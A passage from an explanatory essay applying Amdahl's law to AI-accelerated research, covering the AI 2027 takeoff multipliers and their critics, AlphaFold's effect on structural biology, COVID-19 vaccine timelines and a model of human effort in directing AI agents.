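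The bottleneck is attention, because a scientist can read only so many papers a year. When a field publishes far more than that, its members rely on work that is already widely cited, and a paper with a strange new idea is likely to be overlooked. Researchers know this and choose safer topics, which also suits universities that judge them by how many papers they publish. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to make all of this worse and to add errors. They say that even before chatbots, misused machine learning had affected more than 600 papers in 30 fields. In the terms of the table above, attention is another resource that has to grow, and its G is close to one.

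Their evidence for a slowdown is suggestive but mixed. Scientists who compared Nobel-winning discoveries from the 1910s to the 1980s rated the later ones about as important as the earlier ones, despite the enormous growth in funding. Another study used citations to measure how far papers displaced earlier work, and found a decline. But AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, did not count as disruptive by that measure, which is a reason to doubt the measure.

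A bigger difficulty is that the same figures also fit the opposite conclusion. Progress may not have grown with the number of papers because the easy discoveries had already been made and each new one took more work. In that case science needs much more research just to keep up its old pace, and more research from AI would help, whereas it would worsen a slowdown caused by crowding. Narayanan and Kapoor think the loss of easy discoveries explains at most part of the slowdown, since new tools and fields keep opening up easy problems. Their argument is reasonable, but it doesn't settle how much of the slowdown each cause accounts for, and the forecast depends on that.

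They were also writing about AI much like the chatbots of mid-2025. The AI Amodei imagines would do the reading too, so attention would grow along with output. Mathematicians have already seen some of the problems that the stage in between could bring. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) describes a meeting at the Royal Society in late October where many of them complained about papers that people can hardly follow. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician writes that a colleague found one of his own favourite problems among those solved, and said that as a journal editor he would have rejected the paper.

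In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, Hao and colleagues (2026) analysed 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, and received nearly five times as many citations. But AI use was also associated with a range of topics about 5 percent narrower and 22 percent less engagement between scientists. The AI users may have been more ambitious to begin with, and most of the papers predate chatbots, so the threefold difference doesn't show how much AI would increase a typical scientist's output today.

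Output is three times as high but covers a 5 percent narrower range of topics, so the extra papers seem to be on topics that scientists were already studying, probably those with the most data. This is some evidence against the idea that AI will open up new questions by making thinking easier.

Amodei's forecast is about the number of discoveries that open up a field, which none of these counts measures. At a rate of one such discovery a year in biology, a tenfold rise would be obvious within a year or two, but a doubling would be hard to tell from luck for most of a decade.

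## Whether better-chosen experiments raise the limit

A lab that can't run its experiments faster or run more of them could still learn more from each one. If AI made researchers much better at choosing what to test, progress might speed up even though each test took as long as before. Whether this raises Amdahl's limit was disputed in 2025, in a debate about how fast AI could improve AI.

In April 2025 a small group of forecasters published *AI 2027*, a story in which AI companies automate their own research and reach superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best people at every intellectual task, by the end of 2027. The story's numbers come from a supplement, *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), which sets out four milestones and estimates an AI R&D progress multiplier for each. The multiplier covers only software, and is the number of weeks of work on algorithms without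 AI that would equal one week with it, when computing power hardly grows.

| Milestone | What the AI can do | Multiplier | Years to the next milestone without AI's help (median) | Largest unaccelerated share (f) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | All the coding of the best engineer, 30 times faster and in many copies | 5 | 4 (but a 15% chance of 0) | 20% |
| Superhuman AI researcher | The whole job of the best researcher, 30 times faster and in many copies | 25 | 19 | 4% |
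| Superintelligent AI researcher | Beats the best researcher by twice the gap between the best and the median | 250 | 95 | 0.4% |
| Artificial superintelligence | Far better than the best people at every intellectual task | 2,000 | – | 0.05% |

The multipliers turn more than a century of work into about a year. The last column is derived from Amdahl's limit and is not in the forecast. A speedup of 5 is possible only if f is at most 1/5, even when everything else takes no time. In a 40-hour week, the work that AI does not speed up could therefore take at most eight hours at the first milestone and 72 seconds at the last.

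Steve Newman, a software engineer who writes the blog Second Thoughts, made this objection in *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* (Newman, 2025). He called the AI 2027 forecast the best-researched case for fast progress, but argued that speedups above a thousand are possible only if every detail of the research process gets faster. In his experience, Amdahl's law often starts to matter when engineers try to make a system just twice as fast. He also thought the forecast left out much of what AI companies do, such as collecting and cleaning data, designing tests of a model's abilities and managing training runs.

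### Where the multipliers came from

Kokotajlo and Lifland accounted for bottlenecks. They supposed that a superhuman coder would make coding about 100 times faster, then estimated how much this would help a company that still had to wait for experiments and discuss the results. The company could give all its computing power to its most important project for a while, because the chips would no longer sit idle while people wrote code. It could also run smaller experiments and catch bugs before they ruined a run. Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed a factor for each gain, multiplied the factors to get 5.8, and lowered the result to 5.

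They reached 25 for the superhuman researcher in a similar way:

| Change | Factor | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone works 30 times faster | 7 | Small polls on how much researchers would slow down with less computing power |
| There are 30 times as many workers | 3 | A guess |
| Everyone is as good as the best researcher | 2.5 | Half the gain reported in a survey of eight people |
| The copies share the same blind spots | About 0.5 | "We wildly guess" |
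| Together | 26 | |

The first row already includes a large penalty for scarce computing power. Researchers who work 30 times faster have only a thirtieth as much computing power for each hour of their own work, so the forecasters cut a thirtyfold gain to a sevenfold one. In one of the polls, the median answer from six respondents was that they would work at 60 percent of their present speed with a tenth of the computing power. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered that figure to 40 percent because they thought work at the leading companies needs more computing power.

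The multipliers above 25 depend almost entirely on how far an AI could surpass people in research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments are worth running and drawing the right conclusions from them. The eight people surveyed were friends of the forecasters and worked, or had worked, at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Their median answer was that a company staffed entirely with its best researchers would progress 6.25 times as fast as one staffed with its median researchers, and 3.25 times as fast if only research taste differed. The superintelligent researcher is two such gaps in taste above the best person, which multiplies 25 by 3.25 squared, or about 10, to give 250. Another factor of eight, extrapolated from the previous factor, raises the multiplier to 2,000.

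### The reply as a formula

The forecasters Kokotajlo and Lifland expected someone to cite Amdahl's law and included a reply. They imagined an AI that is brilliant at choosing experiments but useless at carrying them out, which takes half of researchers' time and gets no faster. Progress could still more than double if the AI picks much better experiments, even though Amdahl's law seems to limit the speedup to two.

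They made this argument in words. The formula below is not theirs, but it is a simple way to write down what they meant. Let q be the average progress from one experiment, relative to before. Progress per month is the number of experiments finished in a month times the progress from each, so

Speedup = q / (f + (1 − f)/N)

Speedup here means how many times more progress the company makes in the same time. When q is 1, the speedup follows Amdahl's law. As N grows, the speedup approaches q/f instead of 1/f. In the forecasters' example f is 0.5, so if the AI chooses experiments in no time, the speedup is 2q, which is above two if the AI's choices are any better than people's. If the AI takes as long to choose as people did, N is 1 and the speedup is q, so the experiments would have to be more than twice as good for the speedup to exceed two.

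| Unaccelerated share (f) | Limit with q = 1 | Limit with q = 3.25 | Limit with q = 20 | q needed for a speedup of 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 6.5 | 40 | 1,000 |
| 10% | 10 | 32.5 | 200 | 200 |
| 1% | 100 | 325 | 2,000 | 20 |

With f at 1 percent, a speedup of 2,000 requires a q of at least 20, even if the other 99 percent of the work is infinitely fast. If that work went only 30 times faster, q would have to be about 86.

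The reply is correct but incomplete. Amdahl's law gives the time needed for a fixed list of experiments, but someone with better judgement can get the same knowledge from a shorter list. For a similar reason, Agrawal and colleagues' formula for scientific productivity has no 1/f limit.

It is uncertain whether q could reach 20. The survey's 3.25-fold gap between median and best researchers is a guess by eight people about a hypothetical company, and reaching 20 would require compounding that gap about two and a half times. Kokotajlo and Lifland think an AI at the limits of intelligence could exceed the best people by a factor of at least 1,000, because research taste shows no sign of levelling off among the most able people they know of. That is a reason to expect some room for improvement beyond the best people, but it gives little basis for estimating how much.

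In *When Decades Become Days*, on Second Thoughts, Newman later gave an example of how these gains might combine. The story of *AI 2027* ends with research going about 2,500 times faster. He suggested that an AI could reach that speed by choosing experiments that are 10 times better, learning 5 times more from each, avoiding the bugs that waste half of them, and using 25 times less computing power per experiment. The first three multiply to a q of 100. The fourth shrinks f, because experiments that need less computing power take less time on the same chips. If waiting for chips were the only delay, f would fall to 4 percent, and 100/0.04 is 2,500. Newman thought that any one of the four would be a remarkable achievement.

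### Do the gains multiply?

Newman answered the forecasters' reply by arguing that AI research consists of many activities, and that overall progress is not the product of progress in each. Better-chosen experiments can make up for some bottlenecks but not all.

A small change to the formula shows how much better-chosen experiments could matter. Suppose that slow work takes half of the company's time and that AI does the other half instantly. Suppose also that 1 percent of the company's time goes on slow work that better experiments would not reduce, such as paying doctors to check a model's medical answers, and that better choices cut the other 49 percent by a factor of q. A given amount of progress then takes 0.01 + 0.49/q of the original time.

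| Progress per experiment (q) | Speedup if better choices reduce all the slow work | Speedup if 1% of the time is out of their reach |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 3.25 | 6.5 | 6.2 |
| 20 | 40 | 29 |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 95 |

The 1 percent that doesn't improve makes almost no difference when gains are modest, but it removes 95 percent of the speedup when choices improve a thousandfold. So Newman could be right about the multiplier of 2,000 and the forecasters about 5 or 25.

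The forecast contains some evidence for Newman's doubt. When Kokotajlo and Lifland multiplied separate factors for everything a superhuman researcher would improve, they got 417, which they rejected because it felt too high. Two other methods gave 26 and 24. They noticed a similar gap in someone else's interviews with AI researchers. The speedups the researchers expected from particular improvements multiplied to about 14 on average, but when asked directly how much faster AI progress would go, they said about 5. People may be too cautious when asked for the total, but it seems at least as likely that the gains overlap, since two improvements that would each prevent the same wasted experiment can prevent it only once.

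Lifland replied in the comments that research taste is a single skill that applies to most of the process, and asked for examples of activities where an AI's abilities would lag far behind. Newman had mentioned data that only human experts can provide, but the forecasters expect synthetic data, which AI models write themselves, to make that less of a problem. Newman also expected AI to become good at choosing experiments long after it became good at running them, while Lifland thought the gap would probably be short.

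### What the milestones mean

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research criticized the objection on different grounds, arguing that each milestone describes the AI's *weakest* important ability. To count as a superhuman researcher, an AI must do everything in the job better than people and 30 times faster, including whatever would otherwise hold the research up. Amdahl's law then sets no limit, because no human task remains.

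Newman imagined 200 activities, each at least 0.1 percent of the work, with AI no help in ten of them. Those ten make up at least 1 percent, so research could go at most 100 times faster. Greenblatt answered that an AI only as good as people at those ten would still do them 30 times faster, which would raise the limit to 3,000 times. He gave the example of pure mathematics, which also has many different activities. If someone made a billion copies of each of the 1,000 best mathematicians and ran them at 1,000 times human speed, he would expect progress to be more than 1,000 times faster. Anyone who doubts the multipliers for AI research therefore has to argue that something other than labour is scarce, most obviously computing power for experiments.

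Newman agreed that his argument had hinged mainly on a misunderstanding. He had taken "AI researcher" to mean what people with that job title do, not everything that goes into a better model. He withdrew the claim that Amdahl's law would limit progress once a company reached each milestone. (Lifland softened the definition a little, and said that an AI could be slightly worse than people at a few things if it did the whole job 30 times faster.)

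The broader definition makes each milestone harder to reach, and the company has only the weaker AI from the previous milestone to help it get there. When it is building the first superhuman researcher, it has only a superhuman coder, so people still choose the experiments. Amdahl's law still applies here, and the forecast allows for it with a multiplier of 5 at the start of this stretch. At that speed, the median four years of human work would take about ten months, or less if the multiplier rises along the way. If the activities Newman worried about raised the human work to 20 years, the stretch would take four years at the same speed. His objection to the multipliers became an objection to the estimated years of human work, which are no better supported. Kokotajlo and Lifland's four years combine a guess of about two years if the missing skills need only new training environments with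 a guess of about five if they also need much more computing power or a scientific advance.

The same applies to the superhuman coder. Lifland argued that coding projects which take people months are full of vague goals and judgement calls, so an AI that could do them all would probably not be far from doing the rest of research. If so, the later steps may be short, but the first is longer, and the company has to take it with little help from AI. In late 2024 four researchers at leading companies put the multiplier at 1.15, and Anthropic estimated its own at less than two in 2026. Newman also pointed out in a later essay that automating 80 percent of engineers' work would not make progress five times faster, because progress depends on chips and data as well as labour. Redwood's formula from the earlier section on AI companies supports his point. If algorithmic progress rises with labour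 to the power 0.55, a fivefold gain needs about 19 times the labour.

Newman still wanted to know how quickly AI improves at messy tasks whose results are hard to check, and whether speedups of this size are possible when the supply of chips, expert help and real-world data hardly grows. He also wanted someone to list everything that goes into making a better model, because nobody could say how much of it fell outside the usual cycle of experiments. He thought Owen's six areas covered only that cycle.

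### The company that thinks slowly

In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (May 2025), Greenblatt tried to work out how much extra labour can achieve with a fixed amount of computing power by considering how badly a company would do with much less labour. He described three imaginary companies, each with the same total amount of computing on Nvidia's H100 chips.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
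|---|---|---|---|
| Time to do research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality | Median at a leading company | Similar to leading companies now | Like the world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total computing (chip-years) | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

AutomatedCorp is a hypothetical company whose AI researchers think 50 times faster than people. Greenblatt guessed that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match what SlowCorp achieved in its week. He argued that if losing so much labour makes a company ten times less productive, gaining as much should make one at least ten times more productive, and his best guess was 20 times. Anyone who thinks automation would speed up research only slightly has to explain why SlowCorp would do nearly as well as NormalCorp, or why the step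 from SlowCorp to NormalCorp is unlike the step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp.

Amdahl's law supplies one such explanation. If people who think 50 times slower make a tenth of the progress, ignoring differences in the number and quality of staff, the formula with N = 1/50 gives a fixed share f of about 82 percent. With the same f, people who think 50 times faster progress only 1.22 times as fast. Enough slowing always makes labour the bottleneck, whereas waiting soon limits the gains from speeding it up. If progress is instead proportional to labour raised to a fixed power, as in Redwood's formula, the speedup makes progress ten times faster, just as the slowdown makes it ten times slower. So the comparison persuades only people who already doubt that research has a large fixed share.

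Greenblatt saw this objection and illustrated it with wheat. A farm with a hundredth of its water would grow far less, but one with 100 times the water would grow hardly any more. He doubts that AI research is at such a point. Computing power for research has grown more than ten-million-fold since 2012, and neither computing power nor labour has become so scarce that more of the other was useless. He also imagined aliens who think 50 times more slowly than people and apply the same reasoning to whether faster thinking would help. Thinking at human speed would evidently help them a lot. He says people have no particular reason to believe that returns run out at exactly their own speed. This is a fair point against any confident claim that they do, but it can't show that returns continue beyond human speed.

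The comments on his post contain better objections than the wheat. One commenter thought the bottleneck was the number of experiments near the size of the largest current models, a number that has not grown since 2012 because the models have grown too. Another added that many ideas that work in small models fail in large ones. Greenblatt replied that a company could aim for smaller models and run many more experiments close to that size. He estimated that this would lose about four years of progress in algorithms, which faster research could make up. He also noted that some inventions from small models, such as the transformer design behind today's language models, still work in large ones.

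Another objection was that SlowCorp would do badly for a reason that doesn't apply to AutomatedCorp. SlowCorp has 625,000 chips per researcher but only a week to use them, and no lab has developed methods for those conditions. A normal training run takes longer than a week. If SlowCorp had always worked under these conditions, it would have learned to train models in a day and leave most of the tuning to software. The tenfold gap would then be smaller, though the commenter could not say by how much.

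A third commenter expected AutomatedCorp's many research groups to have the same 20 ideas 50 times over, and favored a speedup estimate of 10 over 20. Greenblatt answered that even with a harsh penalty for crowding, having 50 times as many workers would give about a fivefold speedup, on top of the workers thinking 50 times faster. Someone else thought that the gains from thinking longer between experiments fall off quickly, but nobody in the discussion had measured this.

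### What researchers at AI companies expected

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews from March 2024 in which five current or former researchers at leading AI companies gave estimates. The interviewers asked them to imagine that a company had 30 copies of every employee, each thinking 30 times faster than a person. This would give the company 900 times as much labour, while its computing power grew at the usual rate.

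| Researcher | Years of progress, and how long they would take | Speedup | Speedup of experiments from designing them better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 years in 4 or 5 | 2 to 2.5 | 1.15 |
| 2 | 5 years in 1.5 | 3.3 | Some, but less than from removing every bug (1.5 to 2) |
| 3 | 60 years in 3 | 20 | 2 to 4 |
| 4 | 10 years in 3 or 4 | 2.5 to 3.3 | 2 to 5 |
| 5 | 10 years in 1 or 2 | 5 to 10 | 1.10 to 1.15 |

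Most of them named the running time of experiments as the main constraint. One said their company already had a backlog of experiments waiting for chips, so more labour would not help much. They disagreed most about choosing experiments. One thought many people are already good at choosing them and that noisy results limit how good anyone can get. Another suspected that a few experiments are worth far more than the rest, and that the AI workforce would find more of those.

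Once labour takes almost no time, halving the time experiments take has the same effect in the formula as doubling q. The last column therefore puts q between 1.1 and 5, far below 20. But the imaginary copies were only as clever as the employees they came from, so the answers are only estimates of what more thinking would add. Nobody asked about judgement better than any employee's, which the forecasters' highest multipliers depend on. The separate gains that multiplied to 14 came from these same interviews, and Kokotajlo and Lifland used the direct answers in one of their ways of reaching 25. They doubled the average of 5, because about half of AI progress at the time came from larger training runs rather than software, and then multiplied by 2.5 to make every copy as good as the best researcher.

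The interviewees were five people the interviewers already knew, so they are not a representative sample. Forethought says their views are probably most typical of researchers who expect fast progress. Even within this group, the estimates ranged from about 2 to 20.

### How the forecasters model it now

The AI Futures Project has since replaced its *AI 2027* forecast with the *AI Futures Model*, published on December 31, 2025, and clarified in January 2026. In the new model, coding and chips together determine how many experiments the company can run, and research taste determines how much it learns from each. The model multiplies the number of experiments by the amount learned from each. Its structure still includes the reply to Amdahl's law, and q appears in it under another name.

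The rest of the model slows the forecast. It includes computing power for experiments as a separate input, so better coding helps less and less once experiments have to wait for chips. It also makes each further improvement in software harder to find, which the old forecast of the time to a superhuman coder omitted by mistake. With Lifland's median settings, that milestone moves from January 2027 to December 2031. About two years of the delay come from a smaller effect of AI on research before the milestone, and about one from counting the computing power that experiments need.

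The AI Futures Project asks whether improvements in taste alone could make progress accelerate after AI has taken over all the research. Better taste produces better AI, which has better taste, but each improvement also makes the next one harder to find. If taste grows fast enough to outweigh this, every doubling of the multiplier takes less time than the one before. Each doubling took about 0.7 times as long as the last in the old forecast, but takes 1.2 times as long in the new model's median case.

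If the first doubling takes three months, ten doublings (about a thousandfold rise) take ten months at 0.7 and six and a half years at 1.2. This calculation leaves out growth in computing power and further gains from coding, both of which shorten these times in the full model. Successive doublings get faster in 38 percent of the simulations, and in 17 percent they speed up at least as sharply as in the old forecast.

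Most of the change comes from a new estimate of how quickly AI improves at research taste. The AI Futures Project based it on how fast AI has moved from ordinary to expert human performance at other tasks. That is better than a guess, but research taste is hard to score, and AI may improve more slowly at choosing experiments than it did at chess. Lifland's own estimate is a 30 percent chance that superintelligence arrives within a year of full coding automation, slightly above the model's 26 percent.

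Very large gains may not require research taste above the human level. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses 8 parameters, against 33 in the AI Futures Project's model, and does not rely on superhuman taste. Its median date for automating more than 99 percent of AI research is late 2032, and in most simulations research output grows 300-fold to 3,000-fold by 2035. In Amdahl's terms, the limit keeps rising because f keeps shrinking while the supply of chips grows. These figures aren't comparable with *AI 2027*'s multipliers, which hold computing power nearly constant. They also depend on computing power continuing to grow at its current rate, whereas the AI Futures Project expects that growth to slow.

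## When cheap thinking changes which tasks research needs

Amdahl and Gustafson both took the list of tasks as given and asked how long the tasks would take. In research, a new tool can change the list. Scientists can replace an experiment with a calculation or overlap steps they used to run in order, and either change can lower the unaccelerated share, f. But somebody also has to check what the machines produce, which raises f.

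### Predicted proteins and laboratory proteins

A protein is a chain of small molecules that folds into a particular shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Working out one shape in the laboratory can take months or years and cost $100,000 or more. In July 2021 Google DeepMind released AlphaFold2's predicted shapes for 365,000 proteins, and a year later it released them for more than 200 million. If predictions replaced experiments, we would expect biologists who used them to do fewer experiments.

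Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025), in *AI in Science: Emerging evidence from AlphaFold 2*, a report for the Innovation Growth Lab, used citations to AlphaFold's main papers to identify researchers who built on it. They compared this group with researchers who built on ordinary structural biology and had similar earlier records. The AlphaFold group submitted new experimental structures at a 45 to 49 percent higher rate but published only 2.5 percent more papers.

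AlphaFold may not have caused this association. Better-funded laboratories may both adopt new tools early and run more experiments, and a researcher can cite AlphaFold without relying on it. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson acknowledge both problems.

Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, counted 61,638 protein structures that laboratories across the field deposited in the public database between 2017 and early 2024, excluding near-duplicates and coronavirus proteins. The rate of deposits did not fall after AlphaFold's release. Laboratories were not just finishing old projects, because more than 60 percent of the deposits near the end of the period used data collected after the release.

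The total number of deposited structures can look flat even if AlphaFold users deposit 47 percent more. Papers that cite AlphaFold account for about a fifth of the structures deposited in 2024, according to *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*, a preprint by Sun, Choi and Yin (2026). If that fifth is 47 percent larger than it would otherwise have been, the field's total is only about 7 percent higher, which is easy to miss in a quarterly count.

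Hill and Stein suggest several reasons why the experiments continue. Structural biologists may prefer the work they trained for. Predictions also contain errors. A comparison with about 100 experimental structures found that roughly a tenth of the amino acids AlphaFold placed "very confidently" were in the wrong position. And AlphaFold usually predicts a protein's default shape, while a chemist may need to know its shape with a drug attached.

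AlphaFold did make one step of the experiment easier. In the most common method, researchers grow a crystal of the protein, fire X-rays at it and work out the protein's shape from how the rays scatter. Working out the shape is much quicker if they can start from the known shape of a similar protein. For proteins without a known relative, AlphaFold can now supply the starting shape. By early 2024, among new structures that reported a starting shape, more than half of those without a known relative had used an AlphaFold prediction, compared with a tenth of those with one. Researchers still have to grow the crystals, though, and these counts don't measure how much shorter the average project has become, so they don't give a value for f.

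AlphaFold's predictions replace structure determination more completely for biologists who study what a protein does and need only a reasonable picture of it. Andrea Pauli's laboratory had spent years trying to learn how zebrafish sperm recognise eggs. AlphaFold's prediction for a protein of unknown shape led the team to suspect that this protein joins two others on the sperm to form the part that recognises the egg. The team did not have to wait for anyone to determine the protein's shape, but it still had to do the experiments that confirmed the idea.

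Hill and Stein compared research on proteins that had no experimental structure before AlphaFold with research on those that did. Work on the first group grew 16 to 25 percent faster, and the gap was 35 to 40 percent by 2024. They found no matching rise in early drug research, which tests whether small molecules stick to a protein, though their estimate is imprecise and companies keep many such tests secret. They suspect that biologists must first find out what these proteins do. If so, a missing structure was only one obstacle to drug research, and the next one now limits its pace.

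AlphaFold also seems to have widened the range of research in its field, whereas Hao and colleagues found that AI use was associated with a narrower range of topics across the natural sciences. Before 2021, the share of experimental work on novel proteins was falling by 1.2 percentage points a year. Sun, Choi and Yin found that the decline then stopped, mainly for proteins that AlphaFold predicts with confidence. They think whether a tool widens or narrows research depends on where it adds the most information. AlphaFold adds the most for unstudied proteins, while many other tools work best where data are already plentiful.

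Predictions probably did replace some experiments. Hill and Stein note that the economist Qian found structural biologists moving away from very well-predicted proteins within narrow classes. Across the field, though, readily available predictions have so far led researchers to choose different experiments rather than fewer.

### Eleven months for a vaccine

The COVID-19 vaccines are the best-known case of rearranged research. Developing a vaccine normally takes ten years or longer, according to GAO, the US Congress's audit office. The first COVID-19 vaccine took 326 days from publication of the virus's genetic sequence to authorisation, a speedup of about 11 relative to ten years.

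| Date (2020) | Event | Days since the sequence |
|---|---|---|
| 11 January | Virus's genetic sequence becomes public | 0 |
| 13 January | Moderna and US government scientists settle on their vaccine's design | 2 |
| 16 March | First volunteer receives Moderna's vaccine | 65 |
| 15 May | US government announces Operation Warp Speed, its vaccine programme | 125 |
| 24 July | Johnson & Johnson begins its Phase 1 trial | 195 |
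| 22 September | Johnson & Johnson begins its Phase 3 trial | 255 |
| 2 December | Pfizer and BioNTech's vaccine receives the first authorisation | 326 |
| 14 December | First vaccinations in the United States outside trials | 338 |

*The immunology of SARS-CoV-2 infections and vaccines* recounts that Moderna designed its vaccine in two days. If software had done this instantly, it would have shortened the vaccine's schedule by at most two days, or 0.6 percent. Moderna could move so quickly because scientists had already spent years working on related viruses and messenger RNA vaccines.

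Much of the time saved came from overlapping steps. GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021) describes companies that combined trial phases or ran them at the same time, did some animal studies while people were already receiving the vaccine, and started large-scale manufacturing before they knew whether the vaccine worked. Johnson & Johnson began its Phase 3 trial only 60 days after its Phase 1 trial. According to the US health department's *Explaining Operation Warp Speed*, the programme would run steps simultaneously instead of eliminating them, which put more money at risk but did not make the product riskier. The evidence doesn't seem to have suffered, since companies applied for approval with more efficacy data than is typical for a vaccine, according to *The quest for more effective vaccine markets*.

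Some steps had to happen in order. All the companies collected early data on safety and antibodies from a small group before they began their large trials. In the large trials, volunteers needed time to receive two doses, and enough of them had to catch the virus for researchers to compare the vaccinated and unvaccinated groups. Researchers also monitored volunteers for side effects for about two months, which more staff or better software would not have shortened.

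CEPI's *Delivering Pandemic Vaccines in 100 Days* (2022), by an international coalition that funds vaccine development, helps to separate the two kinds of time:

| Approach | Days from the start to first authorisation |
|---|---|
| Traditional, one step after another | 3,650 or more |
| Fastest COVID-19 vaccine | 326 |
| Best practice at every step, with a full Phase 3 trial | 250 to 300 |
| Authorisation based on immune response, before the trial shows efficacy | About 100 |

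CEPI estimates that tighter organisation could have saved another 26 to 76 days. Getting to 100 days would mean authorising the vaccine before researchers had counted infections in a Phase 3 trial. CEPI's plan allows about five weeks to adapt a prototype vaccine, eight weeks to test it and one for approval. The Phase 3 evidence would still take as long to collect, but people at high risk could get the vaccine in the meantime. The plan also needs prototype vaccines for whole families of viruses, so some of the work moves to the years before an outbreak.

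Overlapping steps explain only part of the drop from ten years to 326 days. CEPI also credits earlier research and close collaboration, and companies cut the idle time between steps. *From COVID-19 research to vaccine application* notes that small savings, such as faster ethics and peer review, can add up.

Overlap is also expensive. The US government had committed about $13 billion to vaccines by the end of 2020. If a company builds its factory before the trial ends and the vaccine fails, it has wasted the money. AI could reduce such losses by better predicting which candidates will succeed, although none of these savings depended on such predictions.

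Once regulators had authorised vaccines, manufacturing became the slow step. By the end of January 2021, companies had released 63.7 million of the 200 million doses due by the end of March. Supplies that used to ship within a week were taking 4 to 12 weeks, according to GAO.

### The work of directing and checking machines

AI can also create work for people. OpenAI's 722 mathematics manuscripts left mathematicians with many proofs to check, and human review became a bottleneck at Anthropic once Claude was writing much of the code. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) offers a simple model of this work. A task consists of E decisions, and in a fraction ν (nu) of them, the AI agent can't guess what the person wants. Liang calls ν the novelty fraction, and it plays the role of f in Amdahl's law.

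The person's effort, H, has four parts:

| Kind of effort | What the person does | Why it grows with the task |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Tells the agent what they want | Every novel decision needs an instruction |
| Verification | Inspects the results | A bigger task produces more to inspect |
| Correction | Puts the agent back on course | Small errors accumulate, so the person has to step in at regular intervals |
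| Decomposition | Divides the job into pieces an agent can handle | A bigger task has more pieces |

Each part is proportional to E, so

H = (ν + c_v + c_c + c_d) × E

where the three c's are the effort per decision that goes on verification, correction and decomposition. Better agents make these numbers smaller, but a task twice as large still takes twice the human effort. Effort stops growing with the task only if all four numbers are zero. If a single one stays above zero, effort eventually grows in proportion again.

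Liang argues that agents need regular correction because their errors add up. An agent that gets each step right 99 percent of the time has a 37 percent chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake. To keep the chance of success high, someone has to check the work at regular intervals, so longer tasks need more checks.

The match between ν and f is not exact. Suppose that without an agent each decision would cost the person one unit of effort. The speedup in human effort is then 1/(ν + c_v + c_c + c_d), so it is the whole sum that corresponds to f. The novelty fraction alone gives the limit for an ideal agent that makes no errors and needs no checking. Liang simulated four cases, and the last two columns below follow from the results:

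| Case | Novelty fraction (ν) | Human effort per decision | Speedup in human effort | Limit from novelty alone (1/ν) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low novelty | 10% | 0.38 | 2.7 | 10 |
| Medium novelty | 30% | 0.84 | 1.2 | 3.3 |
| High novelty | 80% | 1.99 | 0.5 | 1.25 |
| Medium novelty, better agent | 30% | 0.36 | 2.8 | 3.3 |

At 80 percent novelty, the agent doubles the person's work. At 30 percent, a better agent raises the speedup from 1.2 times to 2.8 times, but further improvement could raise it only to 3.3 times unless the agent also got better at guessing what the person wants.

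The simulations illustrate Liang's assumptions but don't test them. Human effort necessarily grew in proportion to the task at every size from 10 to 5,000 decisions, because the program assigns a fixed average effort to each decision. In the medium case, that average can be calculated by hand as 0.3 for instructions plus 0.05 for inspection plus 0.49 for correcting errors, or 0.84. Liang says the simulations don't prove the model.

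Liang also cites real studies that fit, such as METR's 2025 experiment in which AI made experienced developers 19 percent slower. Liang explains the slowdown by saying the developers' tasks were novel to the AI. But nobody measured how novel they were, so the evidence for a high ν is the slowdown it is supposed to explain. A better test would record how many hours people spend directing agents on small and large tasks of the same type.

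Liang lists five assumptions and what would follow if each failed:

| Assumption | If it fails |
|---|---|
| Decisions are roughly independent | One instruction can settle many smaller decisions, so effort may grow a little more slowly than the task |
| Each decision is either novel or routine | The agent gets some novel decisions right, which lowers effort per decision but leaves it proportional to the task |
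| Checking requires a person to inspect the results | Automatic tests or formal proofs take over, and checking effort can stop growing |
| People know what they want in advance | In exploratory work they find out as they go and must stay involved. An agent with goals of its own would need no instructions |
| The agent does not learn during a task | It needs fewer and fewer instructions, and their number grows only with the logarithm of the task's size |

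The assumption about inspection already fails in part of mathematics. Once a computer has checked a proof in Lean, a person only has to read the statement of the theorem and the definitions it uses, to make sure that they mean what they should. A proof ten times as long doesn't take ten times as long to check. (Understanding it may, but that is a separate job.)

Even without formal proofs, people don't always need to inspect a fixed share of the results. Suppose an AI system proposes a long list of crystals and a chemist tests 300 chosen at random. If none fails, the chemist can be about 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent of the crystals on the list would fail, whether it holds 10,000 or a million. Sampling doesn't work for a proof, because a single error can invalidate everything that follows.

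Liang replies that a check can show that an answer is wrong without showing the right one, so people still have to specify what they want. But an agent with a reliable check can keep trying until it passes, and Liang's formula for checkable work allows for that. When half the decisions are novel, human effort per decision falls from 0.57 with no automatic checking to 0.12 with complete automatic checking, and the speedup rises from 1.8 to 8.3. This gain depends on Liang's assumption that an agent with a check corrects 80 percent of its errors. The gain would be smaller in laboratory science, where the check is often another experiment.

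The claim that agents don't learn during a task is also doubtful. Liang argues that current agents can refer back to what they have read while working, but their underlying abilities don't change. Referring back may be enough for this purpose, since an agent that keeps a list of its user's corrections might ask fewer questions in the tenth hour than in the first. Counting the instructions people give in the first and second halves of long tasks would show whether this happens, but Liang has no such counts.

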